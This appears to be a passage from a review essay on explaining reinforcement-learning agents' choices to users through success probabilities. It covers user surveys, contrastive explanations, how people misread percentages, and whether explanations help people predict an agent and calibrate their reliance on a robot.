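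This removes R, the slip factor and both constants from the calculation, leaving log(Q/Q_min) / log(Q_max/Q_min), where Q_min and Q_max are the Q-values that give the lowest and highest results. For example, if Q-values range from 10 to 90 and one action has a Q-value of 39, the program outputs 62%. It would also output 62% if Q-values ranged from 1 to 9 and the action had a Q-value of 3.9. The result doesn't depend on whether the car ever finished a lap.

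Both percentages are also averages over all twelve actions, including ones the car would hardly ever choose, so they don't measure the agent's chance of finishing when it drives normally. Portugal and colleagues suggest that the learning-based method gives the better estimate where a second network is practical, and that introspection suits more complex tasks or limited computing power. The car-racing results don't support this advice, because nobody compared either percentage with the share of laps the car completed. The advice may still be good in general.

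That comparison takes the same number of episodes for all three methods. To measure a success rate near 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 385 episodes. A simulator could run them almost instantly in the six rooms, but a household robot that needs five minutes for each attempt would take 32 hours, and that would cover only one action in one state. By then, the developer would also have an up-to-date counted success rate for that action and could give the user that figure instead.

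## How people rated success probabilities against Q-values

Once a robot has a success probability, it needs a sentence to put it in. Cruz and colleagues wrote two kinds for their 2022 survey, which amount to these templates:

- **Why?** "I [action taken] because it has a [figure] probability of [goal]."
- **Why not?** "I did not [action rejected] because it has a [figure] probability of [goal], while [action taken] has a [figure] probability."

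A designer can write the phrases for the actions and the goal in advance. The program then only has to identify the action the user asked about and look up the figures. For comparison, Cruz and colleagues wrote a version of each sentence with Q-values. After the robot went through the right-hand door of room 0, some participants read "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621." Others read a sentence that gave the reason as "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table".

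The templates make sense only if the robot took the action with the highest figure. In this example it didn't, since another sentence in the survey gives the left-hand door of the same room a probability of 95.8%. If a user had asked why the robot didn't go left, the template would have produced "I did not move to the left because it has a 95.8% probability of reaching the table, while moving to the right has an 89.7% probability." A program should check for this case and give the real reason, for example that the robot was exploring.

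The "why" template hides the problem because it mentions only one action. The sorting arm in the survey explains a move to the right by its 55.1% chance of success, although grabbing an object from the same position had a 60.8% chance. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why the arm moved right probably wants to know why it didn't grab an object instead, which the explanation leaves out.

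### The survey

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They accepted only workers with a good record and paid each $2.50 for a survey expected to take 12 minutes. They excluded about a fifth of the participants, who had finished in less than five minutes and might not have answered carefully. Of the remaining 183, 150 had no professional experience of machine learning.

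Everyone saw four scenarios in the same order: the small grid, presented as an island; the simulated robot in the six rooms; the sorting arm; and videos of a real Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a physical version of the rooms. In each scenario, the robot explained one action with a standalone answer to "why?" and a second with a contrastive answer to "why not?"

For each action, participants saw the situation before and after the action, the question, and one answer. The survey program randomly assigned them an answer that used either Q-values or success probabilities, so nobody compared the two versions side by side. Participants then rated the explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

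They had also rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. Cruz and colleagues called the 84 people who chose 0 to 2 non-experts and the 22 who chose 8 to 10 experts. The other 77 are in neither group. These are the average ratings:

| Group | Sentence | All | Standalone | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Q-value | 1.94 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Non-experts | Success probability | 7.56 | 7.25 | 7.88 |
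| Experts | Q-value | 7.33 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| Experts | Success probability | 8.36 | 8.58 | 8.15 |

Cruz and colleagues concluded that success probabilities are a suitable basis for explanations to non-experts. Non-experts rated contrastive answers slightly higher than standalone ones, while experts found both acceptable and slightly preferred standalone answers.

### What the ratings support

Cruz and colleagues tested whether each sentence's average rating differed from 5, the average they would expect from random answers. All 16 averages did. But the published significance tests don't compare the Q-value sentences with the probability sentences, and both kinds could have passed even if every sentence had averaged 8.

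The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough version of the missing comparison. The 84 non-experts gave 672 ratings, about half for each kind of sentence. Each person's eight ratings aren't independent, so a cautious calculation counts each person once, as if 42 people had rated each kind. Even then, the non-experts' gap of 5.62 points is nearly ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance can't plausibly explain it. The experts' gap of 1.03 points is only 1.4 times its standard error, so they may not have preferred probabilities at all.

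Cruz and colleagues also report that ratings varied much less for the probability sentences than for the Q-value sentences. This is true of the whole sample, probably because experts and non-experts both rated the percentages highly but disagreed about Q-values. Among non-experts alone, ratings varied more for probabilities, with a standard deviation of 2.80 compared with 2.49 for Q-values.

The experts' average rating of 7.33 for Q-value sentences is surprising, because even an engineer can learn very little from a single Q-value without knowing the rewards or the discount factor. The experts reported their own expertise, and people who rate their own knowledge highly may rate other things highly too.

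Raw Q-values are also a weak comparison for percentages, since they mean little to most people. The probability sentences have the further advantage of naming the goal. Non-experts might have rated "I moved to the right because that leads to the table" as highly as the sentence with 89.7%, even though it contains no number. A fairer test would include a sentence like this and one that mentions something in the situation, such as a blocked door.

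The participants didn't work with the robots, so Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness may not have been the participants' main concern. They explain that reinforcement-learning tasks take a long time. A longer survey would have cost more per person, so they could have recruited far fewer people, and the participants might have lost patience before the last scenarios. Cruz and colleagues didn't measure trust or test whether people understood the explanations, but they propose to do both in later work. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) collects ratings and also counts how many questions people answer correctly about what the agents will do, which is a better test of understanding.

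The survey's main limitation is that it compared wordings, not methods. Cruz and colleagues took the percentages from counting and from the introspection-based formula, but participants couldn't tell which method a percentage came from, and no sentence used a P-value. For the exit from room 1, the three methods gave success probabilities of 4.76%, 14.60% and 22.67%. A user who read any of these in the sentence "I did not take the exit because it has a …% probability of reaching the table" would have no reason to doubt it.

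At least one percentage in the survey was probably wrong. The arm's move to the right has a Q-value of 0.237, and the full-success reward R is 3. The calculation should be:

1. Dividing 0.237 by 3 gives 0.079, which has a base-10 logarithm of −1.102.
2. Half of that is −0.551.
3. Adding 1 gives 0.449, or 44.9%.

The published figure of 55.1% matches the result of step 2 without its minus sign, so someone may have left out the last step. The participants still rated this sentence well above 5.

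The island figures raise a similar doubt. Cruz's lecture slides give 65.6% and 73.6% as the chances of success for two actions in the same cell, but the survey assigns them to two different cells. Such mistakes would matter a great deal to someone relying on the robot, but they don't affect ratings of how useful a sentence sounds, so a robot that made up its percentages could have scored just as well.

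### Standalone and contrastive answers

The survey can't show whether contrastive answers are better than standalone ones, because each action came with only one form of answer. A difference in ratings could come from the form or from the situation. The table gives the t-score of each sentence, which is the distance of its average rating from 5, measured in standard errors:

| Scenario | Form | Success probability | t, Q-value sentence | t, probability sentence |
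|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | Standalone | 65.6% | −8.8 | 9.0 |
| Island | Contrastive | 73.6% against 0% | −2.8 | 14.8 |
| Simulated rooms | Standalone | 89.7% | −7.6 | 12.8 |
| Simulated rooms | Contrastive | 100% against 0% | −5.2 | 24.8 |
| Sorting arm | Standalone | 55.1% | −6.5 | 9.5 |
| Sorting arm | Contrastive | 60.8% against 38.4% | −9.1 | 4.8 |
| Real Nao | Standalone | 100% | −5.0 | 8.3 |
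| Real Nao | Contrastive | 95.8% against 89.7% | −4.7 | 24.4 |

The contrastive answer has the higher t-score in three scenarios but the lower one for the arm, whether it used probabilities or Q-values. The arm's result may be due to the question. The arm was above the unsorted objects and picked one up, and the user asked why it hadn't moved left. The obvious answer is that it had nothing to deliver yet, which neither two percentages nor two Q-values convey.

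The difference is also small for the probability sentences. Non-experts rated the contrastive ones 0.63 points higher, which is only about twice the standard error even if every rating is treated as independent. Contrast raised ratings of the Q-value sentences more, by 1.12 points. A second Q-value at least gives readers a rough scale, because they can see that 1 is more than −1.

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested the two forms on the same actions. His agents are belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences rather than reinforcement learning, so a program can list the reasons for an action directly. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague who has a coffee machine isn't in her office. If the user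 asks why the agent took its own card instead of someone else's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

Winikoff analysed the responses of 104 people to explanations from a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, everyone saw both forms for each situation and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the last two. But the group given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group given full ones. On a five-point scale, its median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17.

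Neither form of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had received none. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce trust.

These results don't confirm the 2022 survey's finding about contrast, because the two studies use "contrastive" for opposite changes to the answer. Winikoff's contrastive answers are shorter than the full ones because they leave out every reason that doesn't distinguish the two actions, while the survey's are longer than the standalone ones because they add a second figure. If brevity raised trust in Winikoff's study, a robot might do better with "Left is more likely to work" than with two percentages.

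Winikoff's study also shows how a contrast can go wrong. One explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both options. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests this was because they had never expected the robot to throw the pancake. He therefore recommends letting users name the alternative. The "why not?" template already does this, but a program that answers a plain "why?" with a contrast has to guess which alternative the user has in mind.

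The kind of explanation people want also depends on what they plan to do with it. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared explanations of automated behaviour in smart environments. Some were causal, giving the cause of what happened, and others were counterfactual, describing what would have had to be different for something else to happen. Participants found causal explanations easier to read and preferred them under time pressure. They strongly preferred counterfactual ones when they had a high need for an explanation or wanted to change the situation.

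A user who wants to change the robot's choice can't tell from two success probabilities what she could move or repair. Cruz and colleagues want non-experts to rate explanations that combine the goal with features of the situation.

### How people read a percentage

Cruz and colleagues assume that non-experts understand a sentence such as "it has a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position". Research on weather forecasts suggests that many would misread it. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the people in New York chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third did so in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most popular answer in all four European cities was that it would rain 30%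 of the time.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast's missing *reference class*, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems with the drug Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have problems, but many thought they would have them in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

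The robots' sentences could also be misread. Someone who hears that the arm has a 60.8% probability of completing its task could expect it to sort about 60% of the objects, but the figure is supposed to mean that it sorts all six in about 60% of attempts. Someone who reads it the first way might accept an arm that fails to finish the task two times in five. Nobody has tested how people read these particular sentences, and people could rate them as highly useful under either reading.

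*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, recommends stating the reference class, as in "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". A robot could follow this advice, but what it can truthfully say depends on where its figure came from:

- With a counted rate, it can report its record: "I have gone this way 100 times and reached the table 68 times."
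- With a P-value, it can make a prediction: "If I went this way 100 times, I'd expect to reach the table about 68 times."
- With a converted Q-value, it can say neither unless developers have checked the figures against real attempts, because the formula doesn't refer to any set of attempts.

The survey's templates hide this difference by using the same words for every method.

All the percentages in the survey except 0% and 100% had a decimal place, which probably didn't help. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) showed 3,422 people an invented estimate of their risk of kidney cancer, with up to three decimal places. People were slightly more likely to believe whole numbers and remembered them better. With one decimal place, the odds that they recalled the risk even approximately were about a third lower. These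 risks were around 2%, where a decimal place matters more than at 65.6%, so a robot loses nothing by rounding to 66%. Its estimates are seldom accurate to a tenth of a point anyway.

The evidence is less clear on whether to use percentages or frequencies. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on health risks and found strong evidence that a probability feels larger as "1 in 10" than as "10%" or "10 in 100", and that the last two feel about the same. But in three of the four cases tested in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did. Half of the 14 people interviewed for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* said frequencies were hard to understand, and one found "190 out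 of 1000" difficult to imagine. Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence about which formats people prefer.

They also report that perceptions change with *framing*, or whether the same fact is described as a gain or a loss. A robot with a 74% chance of success has a 26% chance of failure, and a user may be more cautious if she hears the second figure. The survey tested only chances of success.

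A contrastive answer requires the user to compare two figures. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues) rates most of the evidence on how best to present them as weak or insufficient. It does find strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as "20 in 100" than from "1 in 5", and it reports that adding graphics helps. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that people also calculate better with rates that have the same denominator. A robot with 68 successes in 100 attempts at the left-hand door and 16 in 40 at the right-hand door should therefore say "68 in 100" and "40 in 100". It should add that it has tried the right-hand door less often, because the matching denominators hide that.

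A comparison can also help people judge whether a figure is high. *Beyond Fracture Probability* notes that patients often regard a 20% fracture risk as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. In *Qualitative Evaluation of a Novel Educational Tool*, patients and relatives interviewed about the risks after a hip fracture wanted to see the average risk beside their own. Similarly, the arm's 60.8% sounds mediocre on its own but better beside the alternative's 38.4%.

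Replacing the numbers with words would make matters worse. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that people in Scotland who use avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Even among 19 professional forecasters, ten took it to mean 50% or less. Users could therefore read "I went left because it is likely to work" as almost any chance of success.

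*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) warns that users who take a chatbot's "85% confident" to mean "already verified" will probably check its answers too little. In its experiment, trust fell more when the chatbot was confident about a wrong answer than when it was unsure about a right one. If people react to robots in the same way, overestimates will reduce trust in a robot more than underestimates will. This is a particular risk for the introspection-based formula, which can give an estimate of 85% when the chance of success is 50%.

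## Whether explanations help people predict and judge an agent

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. To test whether it helped, researchers have to give people a task, such as predicting the agent's next move or deciding whether to let it continue. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write that such studies commonly rely on participants' own ratings of the explanations. They want researchers to measure *actionability* instead, meaning an explanation's ability to change what people do.

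They call a measure objective if it comes from observed behaviour and subjective if it comes from opinions. Other researchers use the words differently. For *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an objective measure involves no human feedback at all. These are the main behavioural measures that Gyevnar and Towers propose:

| Measure | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
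| Next action | Picks the action the agent will take | Can be easy to guess; shows little about a plan hundreds of actions long |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the agent will try to do in its next few actions | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Change of state | Picks a change that would make the agent act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
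| Time taken | Answers any of these questions while a timer runs | Very noisy |
| Task completion | Works on a task with the agent | People may do well without the explanation |

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with how often they are right. This tests users in the same way researchers would test a robot's probability estimates, by checking whether events rated 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

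Asking users to predict an agent's action doesn't test their understanding if the explanation reveals the answer. Suppose a robot always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success, and it reports 74% for left and 66% for right. Users can predict that it will go left without understanding anything else about the robot. A better test is whether the probabilities help users decide when to rely on it.

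### Predicting the next action

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people watched clips of Pacman with saliency maps that marked the objects influencing the agent, and predicted its next move. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. They clearly learned something, but possibly from watching Pacman play rather than from the maps.

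*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer-science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, one saw *reward bars* (a chart of the separate Q-values for each kind of reward), one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted each choice before seeing it and any explanation, so an explanation could improve their predictions only by teaching them something that applied to later decisions.

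There was no sign of this. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and didn't improve over time in any group. At four decision points, at least three-quarters of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At another, 77% of all participants were wrong, often because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or threatened a friend. About two-thirds of the few who were right had seen reward bars. But at a later decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. At three decision points, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

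After the game, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and Anderson and colleagues scored the descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers combined groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't, while the benefit of saliency maps was weaker and could have been chance. Participants got credit for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score. Reward bars display expected scores, so some people may have just described what was on the screen.

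Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected large losses from damaging its own side, although after training it attacked friends only when it had no other option. The agent had learned by SARSA, so its value estimates still reflected the random attacks on friends it had made while exploring. With the reward bars, people who had never studied AI could find a subtle error in the agent's estimates that a single Q-value would have hidden.

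Madumal and colleagues got better results with causal answers in their StarCraft II test. They divided 120 people equally among four groups. Three groups could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about five short clips, and the fourth saw the clips without explanations. All of them then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1:

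| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal answer | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal answer | 10.20 |
| Answer naming only the relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. If that answer counts as wrong, people given causal answers were right 68% of the time and people given no explanation were right 53% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The agent's behaviour was new in half of the clips, and people did only slightly worse on those.

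People who received causal answers predicted better than the others, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher or trust the agent significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. People also saw part of the causal graph beside each answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the words from that of the graph.

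A stricter test lets the control group review the agent's history. *CausalXRL* uses this design in a strategy game, where people predict how the agent will respond to an opponent. The control group can go back through earlier states of the game, while the other group sees causal models instead. This tests whether an explanation helps people predict the agent better than reviewing the game does.

### Identifying the agent's goal

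A user who can predict an agent's next move may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. To test this, Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and then the ghosts they made vulnerable, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. The last goal makes no sense to a human player, but a developer looking for faults may have to recognise such behaviour.

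The study had 100 participants, recruited online. Each of them answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a game scene and an explanation of one agent's decision, picked its goal from the list of four, and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also gives their accuracy when they were "confident" or "very confident", calculated from the published counts, and their average rating of how easy it was to identify the goal, from 1 to 5:

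| Explanation | What it draws on | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar training situation | Memory | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 |
| Description and graph of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | Added learning | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 |
| Sentence giving the next action | The agent's existing policy | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | The agent's existing network | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 |

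Towers and colleagues conclude that only the video-based Dataset Similarity Explanation clearly beat guessing for all four goals. Overall accuracy with the expected-rewards explanation was also too high to be chance, but mostly because people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time.

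When given the sentence stating the next action, people identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct for only 100. If they had chosen it equally often for every goal, they would still have scored 36% on this one. Saliency maps were misleading, because the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

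Accuracy was limited even with the videos, ranging from 69.3% for the agent that pursued pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People often mistook the second agent for the first.

The videos were also the only explanation that showed the agent acting over many steps, an advantage that has little to do with finding a similar situation. No participant saw an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the current scene, which might have worked just as well. The result therefore supports showing people behaviour more than it supports any particular way of searching the agent's memory. It is not evidence for success rates counted from memory, because those rates show no behaviour.

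People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. Excluding the videos, the figure was 29%, barely better than guessing. More confident people were generally right more often with the videos, but the most confident answers with the next-action sentence were right 21% of the time.

Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between how easy people found the task with a given explanation and how often they were right. People rated the expected rewards as the hardest to use, but accuracy with them was the second highest. People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the videos (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), but accuracy was 24 points higher with the videos.

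Towers and colleagues compare their findings with two earlier studies. In one, which combined clips of important moments with divided Q-values, people had to choose the better of two agents trained with different rewards. In the other, GANterfactual-RL, people saw game images altered so that the agent would act differently, and had to pick the two sources of reward that mattered most to the agent. According to Towers and colleagues, people in both studies did poorly despite high confidence, and their ratings had little or no correlation with their accuracy.

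### The format people prefer and the one that helps

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. They gave 231 people the complete rules that a simulated self-driving car followed. Everyone got the same rules, but in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program. People watched four short videos and predicted the car's next few moves, first without the rules and then with them.

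The decision tree led to significantly more correct predictions than either version of the text. Tambwekar and Gombolay also scored improvement on a scale from −8 to 8, giving more weight to answers people were confident about. On this score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text and the program was 1.4 points ahead. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, even though it helped them less.

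Participants with more computer-science experience found text more useful than the program by a smaller margin. In the prediction task, those with little experience gained less from using the tree instead of the simplified text. The size of these effects is uncertain, because only 46 participants reported any experience, and they rated it themselves. In comments, people with little or no programming experience often said the program confused them, and one participant called it "functionally useless".

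Before making predictions, participants watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The car followed the same policy in both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car and its explanation, measured by questions such as whether using it would be pleasant or wise. But they did not rate the explanation as significantly less useful or harder to use, and they understood the car's behaviour just as well. The paper's abstract suggests a wider effect on usefulness than these results support. The crash may also have reduced trust, but the data did not meet the statistical test's assumptions.

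If people prefer text even when it helps them less, they may be especially likely to overrate fluent explanations from a language model. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a suitable test, although for planning rather than reinforcement learning. The study assigned 66 people to explanations through a language model and 65 to another interface, apparently based on templates. Participants could earn up to £5 extra for better plans, so researchers can compare the plans as well as opinions of the interfaces. However, the study kept only people who used the explanations at least once and tried at least one solvable version of the problem, which leaves out anyone who gave up because an interface was too confusing. A similar test for a reinforcement-learning agent should give both interfaces the same facts about the agent, so that only the wording differs.

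### Deciding whether to rely on a robot

A user relies on a robot when she lets it act or follows its advice instead of using her own judgement. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) call it misuse when she relies on a robot for a task it does badly, and disuse when she refuses to rely on one that would do better than she would. An explanation that makes people trust every robot more will reduce disuse but increase misuse.

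Wang and colleagues tested this with 160 people and a simulated scouting robot. Each person searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building and reported whether it was safe, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, and so did taking it off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

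Wang and colleagues used two types of robot, one that was always right and one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Robots of both types either reported only their decision, added a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment," or listed what each sensor had detected. The researchers measured trust by asking people about it and by recording whether they followed the robot's advice. They report that explanations improved the robot's transparency, people's trust in it and the team's performance. Team performance is the most useful of these measures, because greater trust does not help when the robot misses gunmen.

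The confidence figure was informative because the faulty robot's sensors gave conflicting readings when it made a mistake, which lowered its confidence. A user could therefore put on the gear whenever the robot reported "safe" with low confidence. A constant 78% would not have helped her choose, even if it was calibrated. However, the robot was a planner that calculated its confidence from a model of its sensors, and it had not learned its policy by reinforcement learning. Its confidence figure was the chance that its assessment was right, not the chance that an action would succeed.

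*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) came closer to testing success probabilities. In the study, 155 people had to get a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, craters and debris that could throw it off course. They could let the robot drive, drive it themselves, or switch at any time. For some tasks, the robot first reported its confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good".

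The program chose the word by simulating 100 runs and comparing the rewards above zero with those below. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move and 100 for falling into a crater. A run could end above zero only if the robot reached the goal in fewer than 100 moves, so the rating depended heavily on how often the robot succeeded. Counting the successful runs would have given a success probability directly. The program planned the robot's policy in advance instead of learning it, but developers could make the same kind of report for a trained agent.

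Teams failed significantly less often when the robot gave reports based on these simulations than when it gave none. People also ended more tasks early, perhaps because a low rating warned them that the task was difficult. Yet they did not report significantly more trust in the robot. The StarCraft II test also showed a benefit in people's behaviour that did not appear in their ratings.

The program chose the word at random for another group of participants. Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, letting the robot drive more after "good" and driving more themselves after "bad". Each person saw the reports for only about four tasks, so those given random words had little chance to find out that the words were meaningless.

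Even the reports based on simulations may have been wrong for some robots. In one condition, the robot followed its planned policy only half the time and otherwise moved at random, but according to the paper, the simulations always used the planned policy. If so, the reports described a much better driver than the one people worked with. The same problem arises whenever a success probability is calculated from one policy and the robot follows another.

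*ReShap* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to test reliance well. In its "trust calibration" task, people watch paired game clips and rate how much they trust each agent. One agent uses its original policy and the other uses a simplified version that is easier to interpret. The ratings can show which agent people trust more, but researchers would also have to compare them with each agent's performance to show whether that trust is calibrated.

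*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has people work directly with a trained agent, so it can measure how the explanations affect the team. In the study, 14 people received text explanations, 10 received audio and 14 received none. With groups this small, the study can reliably detect only differences of more than about one standard deviation. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may need less explanation than other users.

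### What a wrong figure can cost

We can calculate when a wrong success probability does harm from the bonus scheme that Conlon and colleagues used. Participants began each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Suppose that a route takes 10 moves and that driving by hand is always safe. A participant who drives by hand then loses 1 point. Letting the robot drive loses fewer points on average only if its chance of success is above 80%. For a 30-move route, driving by hand loses 3 points, so the threshold falls to 40%.

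An error therefore matters only if it moves the figure across this threshold. Here are some invented cases, using the kinds of error that counting, P-values and converted Q-values can produce:

| Source of the figure | Moves | True chance | Reported chance | What the user does | Average loss | Loss with the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count that includes early failures | 10 | 96% | 68% | Drives by hand | 1.0 | 0.2 |
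| P-value after a recent failure | 10 | 90% | 70% | Drives by hand | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Converted Q-value, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 50% | 83% | Lets the robot drive | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Converted Q-value, γ = 0.9 | 30 | 100% | 34% | Drives by hand | 3.0 | 0 |

The two converted figures assume accurate Q-values, a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty for failure. In the third case, the robot fails half the time, but the user trusts it because its figure is just above the threshold. The same error could be dangerous if failure had worse consequences than the loss of a small bonus.

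The user is more likely to discover that a figure is too high, because she lets the robot drive and sees it fail. If the figure is too low, she drives by hand and never learns that the robot would have succeeded. This disuse can continue indefinitely unless she sometimes lets the robot try when failure would do little harm.

A large overestimate soon becomes obvious. Suppose a robot reports an 85% chance of success but succeeds only half the time. After five attempts, there is an even chance that it has succeeded no more than twice, which would happen less than 3% of the time if 85% were correct. But if its true success rate is 75%, a user would need about 90 attempts to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few people would record that many attempts, so developers need to check the figures before users rely on them.
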